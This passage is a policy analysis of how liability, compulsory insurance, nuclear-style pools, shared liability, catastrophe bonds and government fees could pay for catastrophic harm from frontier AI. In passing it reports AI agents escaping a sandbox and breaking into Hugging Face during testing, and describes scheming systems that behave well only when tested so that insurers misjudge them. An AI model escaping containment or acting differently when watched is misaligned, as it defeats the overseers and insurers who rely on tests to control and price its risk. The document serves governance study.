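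Most of the punitive damages could also go to someone other than the victims. Weil would give part of them to an AI safety fund, and in a note added in 2024, Hanson said part should go to a "much more diffuse recipient" than the victims. If a $100,000 injury could bring in $20 million, some people might try to get hurt. Plaintiffs would still need a large enough share to make it worth proving how close the system came to a catastrophe, because a victim who receives only $100,000 has no reason to pay for that evidence.

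## Requiring insurance and deciding who pays above the limit

Liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay, and the developer has little reason to insure against larger losses. A legislature can require it to do so, but must then decide which companies need insurance, when the duty begins, how much cover they must buy, and who pays for losses above that amount.

Trout gives two further reasons for requiring insurance. A premium turns a distant, uncertain cost into a bill that even an optimistic developer must pay this year. A mandate also keeps safer developers in the pool. If insurance were voluntary, they might decline it as overpriced, which would leave insurers with the riskiest developers and push premiums up.

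Existing insurance policies leave the largest risks uncovered. Brokers generally expect these policies to pay for most of the AI accidents that have happened so far, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. But the policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

An insurance mandate can't replace liability. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes, so a developer that can't be held liable has nothing to insure. Premiums stop tracking risk if gaps in the law or weak enforcement let developers avoid paying for harm, as Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group in comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. If a state required insurance but gave developers immunity for following a safety checklist, the policies would be cheap and cover very little.

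### Who must insure, and when

Trout compares a broad insurance mandate with a narrow one. The broad mandate would require many developers and business users to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, but would let insurers exclude catastrophes. This mandate would mostly rearrange cover that companies already have. The narrow mandate would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial rating, and the policy could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure.

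The narrow mandate would also forbid developers to use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. The nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations are looser, and let a reactor operator show that it has adequate resources of its own instead of buying a policy. The objection to captives is that a subsidiary would do little to correct its parent's overconfidence. Running out of money isn't the concern, since Trout accepts that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay a $20 billion judgment. For developers that rich, a $2 billion mandate is worth having only if an outside insurer judges the danger better than they do.

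The legislature must also decide when a developer has to insure. It could set a threshold for the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure and which the developer knows before training begins. But Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, warns that a fixed size threshold can quickly cover too few models as smaller ones become dangerous. Trout suggests using "effective compute", which is the number of operations multiplied by an estimate of how efficiently current methods use them. If methods became twice as efficient, a model would reach the threshold with half the operations.

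Tested capabilities are a better guide to danger, and Weil wants the required coverage to increase with them. But a developer can't test a model before at least partly training it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. A duty to insure that began only after the test results were available would start too late for an accident like that.

In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) avoids part of this problem by having each policy cover the developer's whole operation for a year instead of a particular model. The insurer would reassess the price after a major change, such as a new frontier training run, the publication of a model's weights, or the appearance of capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated. Reddy also prefers to regulate companies, noting that nuclear regulators license operators, not individual reactor components. A statute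 could combine the two triggers. Planned computing power would determine which companies must insure before training, and test results would determine whether they need more cover afterwards.

### How much cover insurers could supply

Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few specialists might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover at 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit a year, or $30 million to $50 million for a $500 million policy. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit. Trout expects that insurers would not offer policies much above $500 million. Even in established industries, one company can assemble at most about $20 billion of cover by combining policies.

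A $2 billion mandate would therefore need a new kind of insurer. Trout would first encourage the frontier developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as nuclear operators have done. If they did not, the government could threaten to create a joint underwriting association, which would force insurance companies to share the risk. Developers have reason to prefer a mutual because it would return any surplus to them.

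Weil and Trout disagree about what should happen if a developer can't get cover. Weil thinks the system is working if a company has to slow down because it can't afford the premium. Trout thinks stopping AI development because nobody sells the insurance would be a pyrrhic victory. The answer depends on why the developer can't get cover. If insurers accept one developer and refuse another, the refusal is probably evidence about safety. But if no insurer will sell anyone a $2 billion policy, the refusals are evidence only of a small market. A legislature that wants refusals to be informative about safety has to make sure somebody can supply the cover before it requires it.

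Compulsory cover can also be too expensive for the people it protects. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raises the cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. This matters more for customers, who pay higher prices when developers pay higher premiums, than for people who never buy the product.

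### How the nuclear industry pays for accidents

In the 1950s, electricity companies refused to invest in nuclear plants without a limit on their losses from an accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit those losses and guarantee compensation for the public. The act now lets the government add new reactors to the scheme until the end of 2065, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

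The first layer is the $500 million of private liability insurance that each plant site must have. Sites buy it from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurance companies. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million a site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.3 percent of the limit, compared with the 6 to 10 percent that insurers might charge for AI. The $500 million is a lifetime total for the site, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* page, so one accident can use it up.

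The second layer is money that operators pay only after an accident. If the harm exceeds $500 million, they split the excess equally across all large reactors, up to $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this can raise about $15 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives an older figure of $13 billion. A 5 percent surcharge can add another $7.9 million per reactor, which brings the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion.

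Victims could wait more than six years for the full second layer, because the Code of Federal Regulations limits the payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year for each accident, or about $2.3 billion a year from the whole industry. Operators must show each year that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit. If an operator refuses to pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can pay that operator's share and recover the money from the operator's property.

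The operators owe nothing above $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the act doesn't say where the money would come from. In return for this cap, the operators accept all liability for harm to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

No accident has yet tested the upper layers of US nuclear liability coverage. The most expensive so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million. The Congressional Research Service compares the US cap with the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation and damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. The cap for a three-reactor accident would be $47.8 billion, about half that amount.

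The scheme is better at compensating victims than at punishing the operator responsible. An operator whose reactor caused $16.3 billion of harm would pay about $166 million into the second layer for each reactor it owned, the same as every other operator. For an operator with one reactor, that is about 1 percent of the harm. The operator would probably also lose the reactor, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. A developer whose model attacked a power grid would lack that incentive because it would still have its data centres.

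The industries also differ in size. If five frontier developers each paid $166 million, they would raise only $830 million. To match the nuclear industry's second layer, each would have to contribute about $3.2 billion.

### Trout's version for frontier AI

Trout would apply the nuclear approach to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. A statute could define them by the amount of damage, how the system failed, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as critical infrastructure).

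Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for the harm from such an event. They would lose most defences based on their own care or the victim's conduct, though they could still argue that the victim wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage. Liability would also be exclusive. If a power company carelessly gave an AI agent control of its grid and the agent caused a blackout, the victims could sue the agent's developer but not the power company. Exclusive liability usually restricts only whom the victims can sue, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out, so the developer might still recover money from the power company afterwards.

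Exclusive liability makes insurance easier to find because insurers don't have to set money aside for the same accident under the developer's policy, the power company's policy and several others. It also gives the developer a clear responsibility that it can't pass to a smaller company. However, the power company has less reason to be careful unless the developer can recover money from it.

The definition includes near misses, so the break-in at Hugging Face might qualify if a court decided that it could easily have been a catastrophe. Under Trout's scheme, OpenAI would then be strictly liable, but only for the harm the break-in caused. Weil's punitive damages would also make OpenAI pay for the harm it might have caused. Both schemes would require a court to decide how close an accident came to a catastrophe, but only Weil's would require the court to put a dollar value on the harm that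 might have happened.

Trout would also cap the developer's liability and require insurance. Trout would set the cap well above what the developer could pay from its own assets, since bankruptcy already limits liability to those assets. Trout uses $200 billion as an example and argues that a much higher cap would reduce AI development without making it more careful. A cap would also keep premiums affordable, which Trout thinks is worthwhile because frontier AI may benefit many people who don't pay for it.

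### A government fee for uninsurable risks

Trout proposes a compulsory AI Disaster Insurance Program for harm too large for any insurer. Developers that train a model above a threshold of effective compute would pay the government a fee for each training run. In return, the government would take over their liability for the disasters the programme covers.

The fee should reflect the expected harm, which depends on how likely each disaster is and how bad it would be. A government department would estimate the severity. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey, answering questions such as how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a particular disaster within a given period.

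Developers want low fees, so they have a reason to understate the danger. Trout would reduce this problem with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people for honest answers when nobody can check whether the answers are right. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts predict that 10 percent will answer "1 in 1,000" and 25 percent do, those who gave that answer earn the bonus. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others expect, so each expert will tend to see an honest answer as the most likely to earn the bonus.

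This works only if most respondents expect the others to be honest, so Trout wants independent experts to greatly outnumber developers. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when it calculates that developer's fee. A developer that understated the danger would then lower its competitors' fees but not its own. Trout would fine respondents who coordinated their answers in advance and reward anyone who reported them.

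In Weil's illustration of punitive damages, the system's expected uninsurable harm is $81 billion. Trout's scheme would charge the developer that amount as a fee before training. Weil's punitive damages would come to the same amount, but the developer would owe them only after a warning shot, and a developer worth $50 billion couldn't pay them. Under Trout's scheme, a developer that couldn't pay the fee couldn't begin training, so the government would never have to collect from a bankrupt company. The scheme also works even if there would be no warning shot.

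The fee's weakness is that it depends entirely on the survey. If the experts put the risk of extinction a thousand times higher than Weil's illustration does, the fee would rise to about $80 trillion and nobody would train a model. A jury awarding punitive damages at least has a real accident to examine. The Bayesian Truth Serum encourages experts to report what they believe, but it can't verify that those beliefs are correct.

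The fee might also fail to reward care. Trout objects that the fees the government once charged nuclear operators depended only on a reactor's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely. A fee based only on effective compute would have the same fault. Trout mentions individual fees, but the sample survey question is about models of a given size, not a particular developer's safeguards. Rewarding safeguards would require asking experts about each developer and giving them access to information that developers normally keep secret.

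Trout would spend the money on public programmes, especially safety research. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, developers would contribute to the ones they wanted, and the government would add to those contributions through quadratic financing. If each contributor gives an amount c, the project receives

(the sum of √c over all contributors)²

with the government paying the difference. A single developer that gave $50 million would get no extra money, because the formula returns $50 million. If five developers gave $10 million each, the project would receive $250 million, including $200 million from the government.

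The formula favours research that helps the whole industry. In the earlier example, none of five developers would pay for a $600 million safety technique alone. Under quadratic financing, each could contribute $24 million and the government would add the other $480 million. But the formula is easy to cheat. One developer could pose as several, or pay others to contribute, so the government would have to check who was really paying.

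Money spent on research isn't available for victims, so after a disaster the government would have to compensate them from general taxation or borrowing. The programme is therefore closer to a tax on risk than to ordinary insurance, as Trout acknowledges. In an extinction, nobody would be left to compensate, so the tax would be the only useful part of the programme.

### Sharing the loss among developers

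Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, all the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Friedman calls this shared residual liability. Many US states already use a similar system for insurance companies, in which the surviving insurers contribute when one fails.

A formula would set each developer's contribution according to its risk, and might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, also uses a formula to charge riskier banks more. But Friedman's suggested inputs mostly measure size. A large developer with excellent safeguards could owe more than a small, reckless one, so the formula would also need to measure how careful each developer is.

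Friedman argues that the arrangement would encourage developers to watch each other. A company that might have to pay for a competitor's disaster has a reason to share its safety tools with that competitor and to press for outside audits. The statute could exempt agreements on these measures from competition law. Friedman also expects developers to form mutual insurers to cover each other's disasters, with better terms for developers that meet higher standards.

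The main worry about making other developers share the bill is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay. The simplest protection is to make them pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, so that it has as much to lose as under ordinary liability. Friedman notes that bankruptcy might be harmful, for instance if the company was close to an important safety discovery or a less careful competitor bought its models. The law could instead require the others to pay damages above a fixed sum and the responsible company to repay them over time.

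Sharing the loss among developers increases the money available, but not by enough for the worst disasters. If five developers are worth $50 billion each, they can pay $250 billion between them. When a reader suggested joint and several liability, Weil replied that it would raise the largest harm a court could compensate by less than a factor of ten. Weil nevertheless now supports shared residual liability as one way to pay for larger harms.

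The developers' wealth might also shrink when victims needed it. Reti and Weil expect an AI catastrophe to make AI companies' shares fall sharply. Much of a developer's value may depend on what investors expect its models to earn, and a disaster would probably lower those expectations. Friedman's system could then bankrupt several companies, including careful ones.

### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds avoid this problem by collecting the money in advance. Under Reti and Weil's proposal, a developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell bonds to investors such as hedge funds. The entity would keep the money in safe assets while the developer paid the investors interest. If a specified AI disaster happened, some or all of the money would go towards compensation and the investors would lose it. Otherwise, they would get it back when the bonds matured.

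Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would demand another four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk. A developer would therefore pay 10 to 14 percent of the amount covered each year. They estimate that initial cover could reach $500 million, assuming five developers spend $10 million each. At the same prices, $100 billion of cover would cost $10 billion to $14 billion a year.

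The bond also needs a trigger for payment. A court award of damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of more than a certain amount of computing power, would be faster but may not match the harm. A trigger based on total losses across the industry avoids arguments about whose model was responsible, but it weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest that a technical event could release the money into a holding account, with a court deciding later whether victims should receive it.

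Like insurance, a bond can make a developer less careful because someone else pays for the disaster. Reti and Weil would therefore tie the bond's interest rate to an independent index of each developer's safety practices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is sceptical that bonds could do much alone. Bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of the cover in the cyber insurance market, and investors know far less about frontier models than developers do. Someone would still have to carry out inspections and estimate risks, as insurers do.

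### A $100 billion disaster under each design

Suppose a model disables part of the US power grid and does $100 billion of harm, all of which the victims could recover in court. The responsible developer and its four competitors each have $50 billion. Suppose also, generously, that a developer can buy $20 billion of insurance, the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers could supply, and that the bond market has reached $5 billion. The table shows who pays, in billions of dollars.

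| Design | Insurers or investors | Responsible developer | Other developers | Government | Unpaid losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability with no insurance | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Uncapped liability with $20 billion of insurance | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| $200 billion cap with $20 billion of insurance | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| $20 billion cap, fully insured | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| $20 billion cap, with the government programme above it | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
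| Shared residual liability with $20 billion of insurance | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophe bonds instead of insurance | 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Copy of the nuclear scheme, with five developers filling a pool of the same size | 0.5 | 3.2 | 12.6 | Congress decides | Up to 83.7 |

The victims receive full compensation only if the government or the other developers pay. But a scheme that fully compensates victims can still give the developer too little reason to prevent the disaster. Suppose the developer knew there was a 1 percent chance of this disaster, so that the expected harm was $1 billion, and that premiums and fees exactly matched the expected payments. With uncapped liability and $20 billion of insurance, the developer's expected cost would be $700 million, made up of a $200 million premium and $500 million from the 1 percent chance of losing $50 billion. With a $20 billion cap,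 it would be only the $200 million premium. The government programme would add an $800 million fee, making the developer's cost equal to the expected harm of $1 billion. Under the copy of the nuclear scheme, the developer's expected cost would be about $37 million.

The government may end up paying even where its column shows zero, because governments can't credibly promise to leave the victims of a huge disaster without help. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until the government intervened. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a government that agrees in advance to cover the largest losses can ask for something in return, such as fees or better security. The government could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of frontier models.

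### Whether to cap liability

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its cap an unjustified subsidy because it protects nuclear operators from the full cost of a major accident. The criticism also applies to a cap for AI developers, but its strength depends on how high the cap is. A developer with $50 billion in assets loses everything in any disaster whose damages exceed its assets and insurance, so a $200 billion cap makes no difference to it. A $20 billion cap, if insurance covers it in full, lets the developer keep the $50 billion it would otherwise lose. A low cap would benefit the richest developers most, although uncapped liability deters them best.

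A cap on developers' liability is necessary to make the risk insurable only if the law requires developers to insure everything they might owe. An insurer that sells a $2 billion policy owes at most $2 billion, whether or not the law caps the developer's liability, so a legislature could require $2 billion of cover and leave developers liable for the rest. A cap might still persuade investors to put money into a risky industry, as it did for nuclear power, but frontier developers have raised tens of billions of dollars without one.

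Trout's claim that liability beyond about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making it safer is also open to question. Weil argues that less development can be the right result, because negligence law fails to examine the decision to build or release a dangerous model. Trout's argument works only for models whose benefits to other people justify the risk, and a public subsidy could protect those models more precisely than a cap would.

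Removing the cap doesn't solve Weil's problem. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil accepts that no private pool of capital could pay for an AI disaster of that size. Weil relies on punitive damages to charge developers for the excess, but these could make insurance harder to buy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which lists Weil and Trout among its many authors, notes that limiting or banning punitive damages would make liability more insurable, and that scholars disagree about whether this would be better for society.

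By 2026, the two sides had moved closer. Weil now proposes compulsory insurance for harms that private capital can cover, and accepts shared liability and government support for larger ones. Trout's fee would still charge developers for the risk of harm above the cap. The main choice is whether to charge for the largest risks before training or after a warning shot. Charging before training avoids having to collect from a bankrupt company, but the estimate of the risk is mostly opinion. Waiting for a warning shot provides better evidence, but there may be too little money to collect.

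A legislature that is unsure could cap the insurance it requires without capping liability, make the other frontier developers pay when one runs out of money, and charge a fee only for harm beyond what they could all pay together. Developers' own assets would stay at risk, and the fee would depend less on guesses about medium-sized disasters. The scheme would still need an estimate for the largest disasters and an insurer willing to sell the first $2 billion of cover.

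## Judging whether insurers would make developers safer

Weil and Trout both want insurers to do more than pay victims. An insurer with billions of dollars at stake would have reason to act as a private regulator by estimating how dangerous a developer is, inspecting it, requiring precautions and refusing to cover it if it didn't take them. This section tests the claim that developers insured in this way would cause less harm than developers who were liable but uninsured.

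Insurance alone tends to make developers less safe, because of moral hazard. Suppose an uninsured developer has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a disaster. Once insured, it cuts back on testing and the chance rises to 1.5 percent. The insurer then requires some of the missing tests, which lowers the chance to 1.2 percent. This helps, but the public is still worse off than before the developer bought the policy. The insurer would make this developer safer only if it got the chance below 1 percent.

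### How an insurer could change what a developer does

In an article published by the Cato Institute, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that government regulators generally have no information advantage over insurers and are not paid for performance. An insurer, by contrast, loses its own money when it misjudges a risk.

The insurer's most obvious tool is the premium. Suppose a developer pays $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover, and $30 million of safety work would halve the expected loss. If the insurer then halves the premium, the developer saves $100 million and does the work. If the insurer bases the premium only on the developer's size, the work saves nothing. A premium based on size can still discourage the developer from training more models, because each one raises the premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that even this would help,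 since competition pushes developers to release models too quickly and too widely.

For the richest developers, though, the premium is small. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). At that rate, $200 million is about 0.6 percent of a year's revenue. A $100 million discount might pay for extra tests, but it would not persuade the company to delay a major model by six months. Under a mandate, an insurer's refusal to provide cover would influence a developer much more than its prices, because the developer could not legally go ahead without cover.

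Insurers usually rely on past claims to set prices. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them would cause one in ten years is 61 percent. If each developer's annual risk were only 0.1 percent, that chance would be 95 percent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about which risk figure was right, although the correct premiums differ by a factor of ten.

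The insurer would have to work out how a disaster might happen instead. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, thinks this is easier for AI than it was for early nuclear power, because an insurer can cheaply red-team a live model, meaning attack it to see how it fails. But Trout makes an exception for AI systems that scheme against their creators. If such a system behaved well whenever someone tested it, the insurer would give its developer a discount even though the system was dangerous.

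An insurer must also be able to see what precautions the developer takes. If California's complaint is right, an insurer that relied on public information would have missed about two-thirds of the times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. A useful policy would let the insurer inspect the developer's logs and require prompt reports of every escape. Insurers usually refuse to pay when a customer breaks such terms, but here that would hurt the victims. A mandate could require the insurer to pay the victims and let it recover the money from the developer.

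Insurers can make particular safeguards a condition of cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* points to cyber insurance, where applicants fill in long questionnaires about their security and pay less if it is good. The same controls may not work for AI. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. That article profiles Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence about AI risk and so gains if existing methods look inadequate. Even so, multi-factor authentication, a standard cyber control, would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving a sandbox.

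An insurer could also pay for safety research, if it covered enough of the industry. Suppose a new test for deception costs $10 million to develop and would cut expected losses by $4 million at each of five developers. An insurer that covers only one developer would lose $6 million by funding the test, while one that covers all five would gain $10 million. Competition for customers causes a second problem, because the insurer that inspects least and charges least may win the business.

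### The record in other industries

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which Trout finished in December 2025, collects cases where insurers reduced harm and cases where they did not. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from an insurance mandate because it is one of several start-ups competing to help insurers price AI risk and to provide AI cover. Trout did the research before joining the company, with support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

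The best evidence that insurers could make developers safer comes from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium according to an engineering score. According to Trout, insurers in the 1970s estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is the difference between one incident every four years and one every 200. The insurers' estimate was within the right order of magnitude, even though they had very little data.

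Serious incidents at US nuclear plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten. Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but government inspectors were working in the same plants, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the insurers. After states in the 1910s made employers liable for workplace injuries regardless of fault, insurers sent safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved over those years, so it is similarly unclear how much of that decline was due to insurers.

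The evidence from car insurance is mixed. Insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags. One study Trout cites found that drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30 percent safer. Another found strong evidence that the spread of car insurance made drivers less careful.

Pollution is a closer comparison for frontier AI, because researchers have studied both routine and catastrophic losses. For small, frequent spills, insurance sometimes made companies more careless and at best made them slightly safer. For catastrophic risks, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, it appears to have reduced harm. Trout attributes the difference partly to the attention large losses get. Industry insiders said policies with limits above about $100 million receive far more scrutiny than smaller ones.

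Insurers fail worst at making companies safer when avoiding liability is cheaper than avoiding harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, so that there would be no evidence of negligence. This made the company less likely to lose in court but more likely to suffer the same attack again. Some insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have likewise focused on teaching them how to avoid being sued.

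Insurers also have less influence on safety when harm appears long after the mistake that caused it. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the largest lawsuits came decades later, when higher premiums could no longer change what the companies had done. Publishing a model's weights could create a similar delay, since someone might misuse them years after the policy expired.

### The conditions for success and the sceptics' case

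Trout concludes from these cases and from economic theory that insurers do the most good when policyholders' own incentives are poor. Customers can punish a company whose product often hurts them, so insurance adds little in such cases. Frontier developers' incentives are weakest for rare catastrophes that hurt people who aren't their customers. Developers are racing for market share, many of their founders are overconfident, and each would bear only part of the damage if its accident turned the public against the whole industry.

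Trout concludes that insurers could make frontier AI considerably safer, but won't without government intervention. The best arrangement would be a single specialised insurer for the few frontier developers, which Trout's narrow mandate is meant to create. Such an insurer would keep the benefits of its own research, and its large policies would justify inspecting developers closely. Because most of the expertise is inside the developers, the insurer might also borrow engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry has done.

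Strict liability would make this arrangement work better. Under negligence, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer could keep its payouts down by keeping industry standards low. It would help the worst developer catch up with the others but have less reason to make all of them safer. Under strict liability, developers would have to pay for harm however careful they had been, so the insurer's main way to reduce payouts would be to prevent the harm. A legislature that required insurance but kept the negligence rule would lose some of this benefit.

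Trout's paper offers a way to predict what insurers will do, but it does not estimate how much safer they would make AI developers. It relies largely on theory, and Trout notes that few studies are powerful enough to show whether insurance itself made policyholders more careful.

Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota, two scholars of insurance law, are the main academic sceptics. They accept that insurers work hard to contain moral hazard, but see this mostly as limiting the harm that insurance itself causes. In the earlier example, that means reducing the chance of disaster from 1.5 percent to 1.2 percent. They regard a deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, as the absence of insurance rather than a form of regulation. They also argue that competition discourages insurers from making customers safer, because a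 rival can benefit from that work by offering the safer customers a lower price.

Schwarcz has since applied these doubts to AI with Josephine Wolff of Tufts University. They expect insurers to struggle to tell one developer's risk from another's, and so to base premiums on the scale of a company's operations and the industries that use its products. Cyber insurers have made money this way, but insurance can be profitable without making anyone safer. Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently begun scanning their customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic controls.

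The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The sceptics accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses, and Trout accepts that ordinary competing insurers probably would not do so for AI. Neither side gives much support to a mandate that developers could meet by buying cover from any insurer. The open question is whether a specialised insurer could learn enough about frontier models to reduce their risks as American Nuclear Insurers does for reactors, whose designs change much more slowly.

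### What insurers were selling in 2026

Insurers spent much of 2026 preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American had asked state regulators to allow such exclusions, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even in a product that merely contains it. AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions but wanted them available for the future.

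Smaller insurers often use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms for the industry. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three Verisk forms for generative AI:

| Form | What it excludes | Part of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | General liability |
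| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | General liability |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage | Products and completed work |

The last form matters most to a company that sells AI, because it removes cover when the company's product hurts someone or damages property.

Regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, according to Allen (2026) in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. But insurers may not use every exclusion that regulators approve. The lawyer Alana McMullin told Jergler that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would adopt the exclusion forms or how broad the exclusions would be. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. In November, Kenneally told Hinton that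 insurers were writing AI out of policies faster than they were writing it in. That could be true even if most policies had not yet changed.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers explicitly cover some losses and exclude others, and that there are also losses that older policies do not mention.

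Policies that don't mention AI are the worst option for safety. Courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so an insurer may have to pay for AI accidents that it never considered when it set the premium. This creates moral hazard, because the customer is protected and has less reason to be careful, yet no insurer has inspected its safety practices. Excluding AI from the general policy and covering it under a separate one would be better, because the second insurer would have to price the risk. If AI is excluded and no other policy covers it, the company and its victims are left uninsured.

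Frontier developers already have trouble buying enough insurance. Trout wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic could not get enough, and that insurers were reluctant to cover the multibillion-dollar lawsuits the companies faced. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company also disclosed that the cost of insuring its directors and officers was rising, and that it had promised to cover other parties' losses without limit.

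Anthropic's insurance would not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright loss. Since insurers are familiar with that kind of loss, the shortfall shows how far the market is from supplying $2 billion of cover for a catastrophe, though it is weak evidence of whether they think Anthropic's models are dangerous. In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that a severe AI incident might exceed the capacity or expertise of the whole insurance industry, EconoTimes reports. Companies list even remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast.

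Besides lacking data, insurers have good reason to be cautious because one flaw in an AI model could cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 companies $2 million of cover each, and each company has a 1 percent chance of a claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $20 million a year and will rarely pay more than $40 million. If all the companies use the same AI model and would all claim because of the same flaw, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $2 billion in the other. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs about 50 times as much capital. In a comment to the US Treasury on cyber losses, the think tank FDD (2026) argues that private insurers cannot diversify this kind of risk away, and that AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities make it worse.

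Because exclusions are spreading, a legislature that mandates insurance needs to forbid them for the catastrophes the mandate names, as Trout's narrow mandate would. Otherwise a developer could comply by buying a policy that pays for almost nothing, and state regulators would probably approve its wording.

### Four proposals for building a market

Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published four proposals for the US market in September 2026. Allen wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI, not to restrain developers, but each proposal would supply something insurers need to act as regulators.

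The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would run an incident database. The database would first help insurers price common accidents, since catastrophes are too rare to provide much data. It could also help them price catastrophes if it included near misses, such as an AI system escaping a sandbox. Developers have little reason to report these voluntarily, so a mandate would need to make reporting compulsory.

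A working group of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, would examine the exclusion forms. Clearer wording would reduce silent cover and let a legislature see what insurers have stopped covering, but it would not make any insurer willing to sell catastrophe cover.

Under a federal backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the government would stand behind private insurers in stages. This would directly address the shortage of capital. But the more of the loss the government covers, the less insurers gain from inspecting developers, so private insurers would need to bear a large first share of any loss.

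**Licensed independent verifiers** would check developers' safety practices, which would help insurers that lack the expertise to do it themselves. A verifier that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it depends on the developer for work. One hired by the insurer answers to a company that will lose money if the report is wrong.

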